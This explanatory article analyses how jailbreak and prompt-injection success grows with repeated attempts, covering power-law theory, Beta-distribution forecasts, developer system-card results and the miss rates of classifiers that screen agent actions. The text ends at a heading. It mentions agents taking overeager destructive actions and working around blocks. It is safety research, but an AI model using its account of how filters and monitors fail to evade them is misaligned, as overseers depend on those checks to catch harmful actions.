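# How safeguard evasion grows with the number of attempts, and what this implies for filters that screen many candidates

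## Safeguards, repeated attempts and screened candidates

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards to stop the models from giving harmful help, for instance with making weapons. These safeguards sometimes fail, so a person who tries repeatedly to get a harmful answer is more likely to succeed than someone who tries once. Researchers have measured how success grows with the number of attempts, and the growth often follows a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Developers also use the same kind of safeguard to check code or actions that an AI system proposes during ordinary work, sometimes by the thousand, when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. It is much less clear whether the measurements on attackers apply to this second use.

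### Refusal training and classifiers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained earlier models, including o3, either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the apparent intent of the request. For GPT-5, the company judged the safety of the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, in which outputs earn numerical rewards, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. Both methods build the safeguard into the same network that writes the answers, by making some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely.

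A classifier is a separate model that reads a text and returns a score for how harmful the text looks. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule: an output passes if its risk score is at or below a preset threshold, and otherwise the user gets nothing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts such classifiers around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers for the user's request, classifiers for the model's answer, and exchange classifiers, which read the answer together with the request. The final system runs a low-compute check on all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute.

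Cunningham and colleagues chose their threshold by considering its effect on ordinary users. They calibrated their test classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial run, the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

Both safeguards respond probabilistically, but chance enters at different points. A language model draws each word-fragment at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The model can therefore refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plainly harmful requests, with no attack added, to four fairly small open models, 20 times each under varying temperatures and random seeds. Another language model served as the judge (the classifier or person that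 decides whether an attempt succeeded) and labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 attempts.

That range somewhat overstates the danger, because a move from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counts as a change, and requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other category. The share also depends on the judge. For one model, it was 27% with one judge and 32% with another. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest fragment, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the judge. Still, the models clearly answer many requests on some attempts and not on others.

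A classifier with a fixed threshold returns the same verdict, or very nearly the same, each time it is given the same text. But the text varies, because the model behind the classifier writes a different answer each time and an attacker may word each request differently. Some of those texts are harmful but score below the threshold. Submitting one identical text to a classifier a thousand times therefore hardly amounts to a thousand attempts, whereas sending one identical request to a model a thousand times does amount to a thousand attempts to get past its refusals.

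### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The per-attempt probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt on a given request gets a harmful output through. Success at *k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) define success at *k* this way in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, both for attacks and for mathematics problems that a model may try several times.

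For a single request the calculation is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. At least one succeeds in every other case, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A safeguard with *p* = 0.001 holds 999 times out of 1,000. The chance that it has failed at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, after 100 attempts. It reaches 50% at about 693 attempts, 63% at 1,000 and more than 99.99% at 10,000. While *k* times *p* is small, the chance of at least one success is close to that product, so early growth looks proportional to the number of attempts. Growth then slows because more of the successes come on requests that have already yielded one.

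Because requests differ in *p*, the success curve for a set of requests need not look like the curve for any one of them. Suppose a test set holds two requests, one with *p* = 0.002 and one that the model never answers. Their average *p* is 0.001, as before, and applying the formula to that average gives a 63% success rate at 1,000 attempts. The actual rate across the two requests is about 43%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

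### What a filter gets wrong

A safety classifier, a program that tests code, and a predictor of harm can all be treated as filters, which are components that accept or reject candidates. The model or process that proposes the candidates is the generator. A filter can wrongly accept a harmful or wrong candidate (a miss) or reject a harmless one (a false alarm). The miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful candidates that the filter accepts.

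Lowering a filter's rate of false alarms tends to raise its rate of misses, and vice versa. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a filter in daily use. Claude Code is a tool in which Claude writes and runs code for a user, and in auto mode a two-stage classifier replaces the user in approving risky actions. The first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. After a slower second stage reconsidered the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions, but the miss rate comes from only 52, so 17% means about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

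Neither error rate measures how many of a generator's candidates are harmful before filtering. That share is the harmful rate, *h*, and the product *h* × *m* is the share of all candidates that are both harmful and accepted. It is easy to confuse *m* with this product. Kuamr and colleagues, for example, describe residual risk as the probability that harmful content arises and then gets through, which is the product, but their formula gives the miss rate alone.

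The term "false positive" is even more likely to mislead, because safety papers and verifier papers use it in opposite senses. For a safety classifier, a positive is a detection of harm, so Anthropic counts a harmless action that the filter blocks as a false positive. For a verifier, which is a filter that checks whether an answer is correct, a positive is a pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests, and it counts the faulty programs that pass as false positives.

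| Event | Safety papers | Verifier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: the filter accepts a harmful or wrong candidate | false negative | false positive |
| False alarm: the filter rejects a harmless or correct candidate | false positive | false negative |

The denominators can differ as well. Stroebl and colleagues are mostly interested in the share of accepted programs that are correct, whereas the miss rate is the share of harmful candidates that the filter accepts. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that a filter misses 17% of those and raises false alarms on 0.4% of the rest. The miss rate is 17%, but only about 0.17% of the accepted actions are harmful.

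### Where the candidates come from

The formula for repeated attempts does not account for who makes them. An attacker who learns is trying to get a harmful output and uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Cunningham and colleagues recruited such attackers, known as red-teamers, to test their classifiers by searching for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight target questions. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of the questions. The red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries against an older pair of classifiers, and two in about 226,000 queries against an exchange classifier.

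Dividing two by 226,000 does not give a valid estimate of *p*, because the attempts are not independent and *p* rises as the search goes on. One of the two attacks got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. Attempts mostly failed before it was found, but an attacker who reused its strategy could then expect to succeed repeatedly. The attacker therefore gains a reusable method as well as an output.

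Other attackers want the same thing but make random attempts, each a fresh variation that uses nothing from earlier failures. The formula fits this case best, and much of the evidence for the power law comes from it, including the attack data on 159 harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed. Here too the attacker decides what to keep and needs only one success. A thousand failures take some time and computing, but the attacker discards them.

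An ordinary generator works on its assigned task. It doesn't aim to get past the filter and hasn't been trained against it, so any harmful candidates it produces are by-products. Anthropic tuned the auto-mode classifier for roughly this kind of candidate: overeager actions, such as deleting something that seemed to be in the way, and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as private. No one is collecting the harmful candidates that the filter misses. The surrounding system keeps whichever candidate the filter accepts, and a miss does harm only if the system goes on to use it.

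The distinction between a generator whose candidates are screened and an attacker who learns is not perfectly sharp. A generator that gets feedback from the filter and tries again resembles such an attacker in at least this respect. For example, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user.

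Miss rates also depend on where the candidates come from. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, but warns against treating this as the rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate on real traffic could still be higher. In earlier tests of auto mode, the filter missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised. The comparison is rough, because the two sets held different kinds of action and one was tiny, but it is enough to rule out treating *m* as a fixed property of the filter.

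### A thousand proposed actions

Several proposals for making AI agents safe depend on a filter that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a predictor estimates the probability that a candidate action leads to harm, and the system declines the action if the estimate is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the same role to a "Scientist AI", which would check the actions a second AI proposes. The Scientist AI's designers intend it to make predictions without having goals.

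The newest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no output. It also sets a separate limit on the risk of the whole deployment, which is sensible because many small risks can add up to a large one. The paper's safety argument covers predictors with hidden goals, but not harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes are the misses one would expect from a filter that screens an ordinary generator's outputs.

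Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 possible actions for a task, a harm predictor rejects those above its threshold, and the agent carries out one of the rest. Suppose also that the predictor misses one harmful action in 1,000. Applying the attack results with this miss rate as *p* and 1,000 as *k* gives 63%, which is the chance that at least one harmful action gets through if all 1,000 are harmful and the predictor's errors are independent. If only ten are harmful, the chance falls to about 1%. If the agent then picks at random among the accepted actions, the chance that it carries out a harmful one is about one in 100,000.

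An agent would rarely pick at random, though. It would take the action that looks best, and the best-looking option in a large set tends to look good partly because of error, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The predictor's errors may also not be independent, since one blind spot could let through many similar actions. The same miss rate is therefore compatible with very different levels of risk. How well can an operator predict the level of risk from the results on attackers?

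## How evasion grows with attempts, and why it often follows a power law

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues measured how often attacks on language models succeed when the attacker makes many random attempts at each harmful request. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the finding, the negative logarithm of average success fell as a power law in the number of attempts. With *S* standing for success at *k*, the law is

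−log *S* ≈ *a* *k*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models, and between attacks by text, image and audio.

The negative logarithm of the success rate measures how far success is from certain. It is 0.69 when the success rate is 50%, about 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. When the success rate is high, the negative logarithm nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. The exponent *b* determines how fast it falls as attempts increase. Ten times as many attempts cut it in half if *b* is 0.3, and to a tenth if *b* is 1.

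### Success rates that developers report

Most of the recent figures on evasion by number of attempts come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 instead gives a score for robustness against attacks OpenAI already knew about.

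Anthropic's figures mainly concern prompt injection, in which someone plants a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attempt succeeds if the agent obeys. The attacker is usually a third party rather than the user, but the same arithmetic applies, with a test scenario in place of a request.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes a test in which Gray Swan, a security company, measured success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using attacks that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If *p* were 0.047 in every scenario, the rate would be 38% at ten attempts, not far from the measured value, but above 99% at 100. The negative logarithms of the three measured rates are 3.06, 1.09 and 0.46, so the first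 tenfold increase in attempts divided the negative logarithm by 2.8 and the second by 2.4. A power law would divide it by the same factor each time. The results are roughly compatible with an exponent of 0.4, although three points can't establish a law.

The pattern in these figures is more reliable than their absolute values. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of only 16.5% at 100 attempts for Opus 4.5. Anthropic and Gray Swan had by then corrected errors in the benchmark's grading, and the new figure covers only instructions hidden in outside material, whereas the 2025 card also includes results for attacks made directly by a user. The drop from 63% to 16.5% does not reflect an improvement in the model, which had not changed.

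The following table shows how success grew in several other tests. These tests come from the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic also reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The last column gives the calculated success rate for the same number of attempts if every scenario had the average *p*.

| Model and test | Extra safeguard | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | If all scenarios had the same *p* |
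|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | none | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | none | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | classifiers | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | none | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, coding | probes on incoming data | 0.18% | 200 | 10% | 30% |
| Opus 5, browser use | none | 3.7% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |
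| Opus 5, injection benchmark | none | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | none | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The success rate rises with the number of attempts in every row, but always by less than it would if every scenario had the same *p*, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in 13 of the scenarios. In a test in which the model operates a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average *p* in that test was half a percent, but about one attempt in 13 succeeded in that one scenario and none succeeded in the other 13.

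Some of this concentration may come from the attacker, because Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests use an automated attacker that learns and can repeat whatever worked in one scenario. But success also grows more slowly than the shared *p* implies in the two benchmark rows, which use a ready-made collection of attacks.

Extra safeguards lowered success in these tests, but not by the same proportion at every number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, classifiers cut success per attempt by nearly half, but success within 200 attempts by only about a quarter. Such comparisons are unreliable because the tests used few scenarios. When Anthropic added safeguards to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate per attempt fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, yet the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario if the test had 14. In the browser test of Opus 5, none of the 1,290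 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. That is a good result, but the test made only ten attempts per scenario, so it can't show whether any would succeed in a thousand.

Anthropic considers its tests harder on the model than real attacks would be. The automated attacker trains on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each further attempt.

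### Fast decline for each request, slow decline for the average

Evasion grows more slowly under a power law than the formula for a single request predicts. If a request has *p* = 0.01, the chance that the safeguard still holds is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This decline is exponential because each attempt multiplies the chance by 0.99. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remainder by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.4, a remainder of 37% at 100 attempts would shrink only to about 15% at 1,000.

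Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because repeated attempts on any one request should produce an exponential decline, yet the average over all requests declined as a power law. They reanalyzed data from Hughes and colleagues on 159 harmful requests, for versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The decline was exponential for each request separately. If attempts are independent, this result was almost inevitable, but it does rule out the idea that individual requests become harder as attempts accumulate.

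The explanation is that requests differ widely in *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After *k* attempts, nearly all requests with *p* well above 1/*k* have succeeded at least once, while nearly all those with *p* well below 1/*k* have not. At 1,000 attempts, for instance, a request with *p* = 0.01 has almost certainly succeeded and one with *p* = 0.0001 probably hasn't. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*k*.

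A tenfold increase in attempts lowers this dividing line by a factor of ten. Suppose that 30% of the requests have *p* below 0.01, 12% have *p* below 0.001 and 5% have *p* below 0.0001. The share below the line then shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase, and so does the share of requests for which the safeguard still holds. This is the pattern of a power law, even though the probability that the safeguard holds declines exponentially for each request. Requests with a high *p* drop out early, so the average increasingly depends on the more resistant ones.

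### The condition near zero

Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems that make the explanation exact. Both concern the density of *p* across requests, or how concentrated the requests are around each value of *p*.

The first theorem starts from the density. If it behaves like *C* *p*^(*b*−1) when *p* is close to zero, for some positive constants *C* and *b*, then for large *k*

−log *S* ~ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*).

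The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and only contributes a constant here. The curve's exponent is therefore one more than the density's.

The average chance that the safeguard still holds after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to *e*^(−*kp*), which is negligible unless *p* is at most a few times 1/*k*, so only the density near zero matters. The average is then approximately the integral of *C* *p*^(*b*−1) *e*^(−*kp*) over *p*. Substituting *x* = *kp* gives *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*), where *C* Γ(*b*) does not depend on *k*. Success is close to one when *k* is large, so −log *S* nearly equals the average chance of holding and follows the same power law.

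The second theorem is the converse of the first. If −log *S* falls as *A* *k*^(−*b*) for large *k*, then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must behave like (*A*/Γ(*b*)) *p*^(*b*−1). A curve can therefore follow a power law indefinitely only if the density has this form near zero.

When *b* is 1, the density is flat near zero, as it is when *p* is uniformly distributed. When *b* is below 1, the density grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the set contains many highly resistant requests and the average declines slowly. When *b* is above 1, highly resistant requests are rare. A low exponent therefore helps a defender who faces a very large number of attempts. The exponent alone does not determine the success rate at the first attempt, which depends on the whole distribution.

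Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on the 159 requests by fitting a flexible distribution to the per-attempt probabilities. They had to let its upper limit vary because, for most models, even the easiest request had a *p* of only about 0.01 or 0.1. The fitted distributions had the expected shape near zero for the models whose average followed a power law. The exponents derived from these distributions agreed reasonably well with those measured directly on the curves, but more closely for mathematics problems than for attacks.

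Both estimates use the same attempts, so their agreement shows consistency but is not independent confirmation. The density near zero is also the hardest part to observe. A request with *p* well below one over the number of attempts will usually show no successes, so the distribution's shape there comes largely from the fitted formula. This reliance on the formula matters most for forecasts from small tests.

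### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a standard choice for quantities between zero and one. Its density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1), so near zero it has the form the theorem requires, and the power law's exponent is α.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average *p* is 0.4/4.4, or about 0.09. The next table compares this set of requests with one in which every request has *p* = 0.09. The last column gives the average *p* of the requests for which the safeguard has held through *k* attempts, which is 0.4/(4.4 + *k*).

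| Attempts | Success, Beta(0.4, 4) | Success, same *p* for all | Average *p* of requests still holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% | 0.004% |

If all requests were alike, fewer than one in 10,000 would survive 100 attempts. With the Beta distribution, 26% survive 100 attempts, 11% survive 1,000 and 4% survive 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by about 2.5, or 10^0.4.

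The last column gives another explanation for the slow decline. After many attempts, the average *p* of the remaining requests is about 0.4/*k*. After 1,000 attempts on each request, this average is a tenth of what it was after 100, so an attacker needs ten times as many further attempts to reduce the number of remaining requests by the same proportion. The average falls only because the easier requests have left the group; each request's own *p* stays the same.

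The same reasoning applies to a single request that has not succeeded in 1,000 attempts. If requests followed this distribution, the best estimate of its *p* would be 0.04%, down from 9% before the first attempt but still above zero.

### When success grows faster than a power law

Hughes and colleagues found one clear exception, Llama 3 8B, for which −log *S* fell faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, attacks on this model succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so the set had no tail of highly resistant requests to slow the average down.

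The same thing happens mathematically in any set whose values of *p* all lie above some positive minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues show this for a distribution confined between two positive limits, where −log *S* falls as (1 − *p*_min)^*k* / *k* and *p*_min is the lower limit. The exponential factor (1 − *p*_min)^*k* eventually dominates because even the most resistant request has a fixed chance of succeeding at every attempt.

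A more general formula comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They work with the probability that an answer is safe, which is 1 − *p*, and make two assumptions about how it varies. The safe probability has a highest value, which they write as *e*^(−*μ*), and the share of cases within a small relative distance ε of that value is proportional to ε^*ν*. It then follows that for large *k*

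1 − *S* ~ *c* *k*^(−*ν*) *e*^(−*μk*),

where *c* is a constant.

The parameter *μ* sets the limit on how resistant a request can be. For every request, the probability that the safeguard holds on a single attempt is at most *e*^(−*μ*). If *μ* is zero, this limit is 1 and some requests come arbitrarily close to being perfectly safe. The exponential factor then disappears, and the formula reduces to the power law, with *ν* in the role of *b*. The parameter *ν* describes how common requests near the limit are, with a small *ν* meaning that many are about as resistant as the most resistant one.

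Growth switches from one kind to the other at around 1/*μ* attempts. If the safest request is refused 99.9% of the time, *μ* is about 0.001. At 100 attempts the exponential factor is still 0.90, so the curve looks like a power law. At 1,000 it has fallen to 0.37, and at 10,000 to less than 0.0001. An experimenter who stopped at 100 attempts would have little reason to doubt that the growth was a pure power law.

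Halder and colleagues tested models without an added attack and with attacks of varying strength. Without an attack, the success rate grew slowly with the number of attempts, following a power law. Under strong attacks, it grew exponentially for several open models, including Llama 3 8B and a model with 32 billion parameters. For one small Llama model, the highest probability of a safe response to any request fell from about 1 to about 0.9, so even the most resistant request had roughly a 10% chance of success on each attempt. An OpenAI model's curve stayed nearly straight on the logarithmic plot even under attack. The experiments could not measure a remainder below about one in a thousand, so the far end of the steepest curves carries little information.

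The paper also models how such distributions might arise, using the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered internal forces. Each possible answer corresponds to an arrangement of tiny magnets that point up or down. The most likely arrangements form clusters, one of which represents unsafe answers. An attack acts as an outside magnetic field that pulls the system towards that cluster. The model gives a power law when the field is weak and exponential growth when it is strong. This agrees with the experiments only qualitatively, and the agreement can't identify the mechanism, because any mechanism that produced the same distribution of *p* would produce the same curve.

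### Whether the tail is really a power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation of the switch to exponential growth. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so *p* is roughly log-normal. This distribution has fewer requests with *p* very close to zero than any power law does. The condition in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems therefore fails, and the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate.

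The drift can be too gradual to notice. Biroli fitted the model to several open language models, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. With the values for the larger version, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. Over a single tenfold range, the curve would look fairly straight.

Biroli checked the prediction by making 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests. In the data the paper discusses in most detail, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and never settled at a constant value.

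The low starting value is weak evidence against a Beta distribution, because Biroli measures the slope of the share of requests for which the safeguard still holds. That share can hardly fall while the safeguard holds for most requests, so the slope also starts low in the Beta example above, at about 0.13 after two attempts. The later behaviour is stronger evidence, since a Beta distribution's exponent would level off at α. Biroli's fits to the first 100 attempts also matched the later results better than fits based on a power law or a Beta distribution.

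This is good evidence against an exact power law for the models Biroli tested. But those were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used a type of random variation that requires access to a model's internals. A check using variation closer to that of Hughes and colleagues gave a similar structure. The Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed may have different tails. The data on those models could hardly settle the matter, because they cover 159 requests, and results beyond 99% success depend on only one or two of them.

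Biroli's second objection is that the average over any finite test set eventually declines exponentially if attempts can succeed on every request in it, whatever the distribution outside the set. The average over 400 requests is the average of 400 exponential curves. Once attempts have succeeded on all but the most resistant request, the average follows that request's exponential decline. When Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes, the exponential decline began later in the larger ones, as this account predicts.

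Halder and colleagues' formula is correct for a distribution with a true lower limit on *p*. The disagreement is about whether such a limit exists or the test just ran out of hard requests. Their finding that stronger attacks bring on exponential growth fits both explanations, because a stronger attack raises *p* for every request, so a finite set runs out of hard requests sooner. Larger test sets could settle the question. The switch to exponential growth would be an effect of the set's size if it kept moving to higher numbers of attempts as researchers added requests, and the limit would be real if the switch didn't move.

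The judge's errors can also create a false lower limit on *p*. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 100 as a successful attack. A request that the model never complies with will then appear to have *p* = 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the judge will almost certainly have recorded at least one success.

Biroli's results suggest that this is a serious problem. On the same answers, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind review, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the first judge, the smaller Qwen model switched to exponential growth at about 100 attempts. Under the second, it had not switched by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model put the change at about 20,000. The first judge's errors may well explain much of this difference.

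Even the success rate can depend mainly on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests. Success was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% when people read them informally. The paper leaves open how much of the growth under repeated sampling comes from harmful answers and how much from incoherent ones that happen to satisfy the judge. Halder and colleagues also found that looking for refusal phrases overstated success, and used a language model as judge for their main results.

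### What the exponent describes

The exponent depends on the set of requests as well as on the model, the attack and the judge, so changing the requests alone can change the curve. In the Beta example, about 5% of the requests have *p* below 0.0001. If a tester removed them, the share of requests not yet answered would start to fall exponentially soon after 10,000 attempts, even though the safeguard would be no weaker. If the tester added requests that the model never answers, success would level off below 100%.

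The same pattern appears where there is no safeguard. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in the records of a family of small language models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Each problem had its own chance of being solved, a few had very low chances, and the average followed a power law. Resistance to attack can't be the cause there, but both cases involve a set of tasks that vary widely in difficulty.

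Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why such collections are so common. Benchmark designers try to include tasks of varying difficulty and avoid making them all too easy or too hard. Researchers may also pay more attention to results that form a striking pattern, and report them more often. Neither is a strong reason to expect the same distribution in real attackers' requests or an ordinary AI agent's tasks.

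Biroli also considers repeated answers to one fixed wording of a request. Some wordings are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so averaging over the wordings of a single request can produce a power law in the number of answers per wording. The cause is again a mixture of different probabilities.

The same argument applies to a filter. If its miss rate is fixed and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops every harmful candidate falls exponentially with the number of such candidates. A power law could appear only in an average over tasks or kinds of candidate with different miss rates. Its exponent would then depend on how common near-zero miss rates are.

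## Predicting rare failures from small tests

A safeguard can hold through 1,000 attempts and still have a failure probability *p* of about 0.3% per attempt. The chance of no failures in 1,000 independent attempts would then be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so a tester who wants 95% confidence can't rule out that rate. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 failures.

If no attempt in a test succeeds, the highest *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of attempts, provided the attempts are independent. Showing that *p* is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode on, all 1,290 attempts failed, which would put the limit at 0.23% if they were independent. But the test covered only 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, so an attacker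 might still succeed within ten attempts in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Widely used models answer billions of queries, so nobody can test them at full scale. Researchers instead measure how *p* varies across a small set of requests and use that to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test.

### Extrapolating from 100 attempts per request

The simplest way to forecast is to estimate each request's *p* as the share of test attempts that succeeded, then apply the formula for repeated attempts. This fails for requests with no successes in the test, because an estimated *p* of zero predicts that no number of attempts will ever succeed. A request with *p* = 0.001 will usually show no success in 100 attempts but will probably show at least one in 1,000.

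In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, an estimator developed at the University of Rochester and Microsoft. It fits a Beta distribution to the success counts of all requests at once and allows for chance in each count. If a request has no successes, SABER treats this as evidence that its *p* is small, but not that it is zero.

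The forecast starts from the success rate measured in the test and follows the power law that a Beta distribution implies. If *S*_*j* is the measured success rate at *j* attempts, the forecast for a larger number *k* is

1 − *S*_*k* ≈ (1 − *S*_*j*) (*j*/*k*)^α.

In the earlier example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the safeguard still holds for 26% of requests after 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies this share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 10.5%. The exact value is 10.6%.

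To test SABER on real attacks, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 harmful requests that Hughes and colleagues used. They sampled 100 of these attempts per request, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The table gives the results for attacks by random variation.

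| Model attacked | Judge | Measured success at 1,000 attempts | Simple forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | benchmark's own classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | benchmark's own classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and for a developer a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one. A Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The forecasts for those two were still within 2.3 points, probably because each forecast starts from a measured success rate and extrapolates to only ten times as many attempts.

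Testers gain more from adding requests than from making many attempts at each. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With the real data, cutting requests from 159 to 40 raised the mean error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Their results also show why success at one attempt is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations were less successful at the first attempt than attacks written by a specially trained model. The random variations had overtaken the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The success rate grew faster for the attack with the larger fitted α, which was 0.37 for the random variations and 0.16 for the trained model.

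The paper's own remark about α gets this backwards. It claims that risk grows rapidly when α is small, so that an attacker needs surprisingly few attempts to reach a high success rate. By its own formula, the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate *T* is

*j* ((1 − *S*_*j*) / (1 − *T*))^(1/α).

Suppose the safeguard holds for 26% of requests after 100 attempts, and the attacker wants to reduce this to 5%. By the formula, this takes about 800 attempts in total if α is 0.8 and about 6,200 if α is 0.4. Evasion therefore grows more slowly when α is smaller, as the mixture theorems also imply. The mistaken remark doesn't affect the forecasts, which use the formula, but ranking attacks by the remark would put them in the wrong order.

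### What the judge's errors do to a forecast

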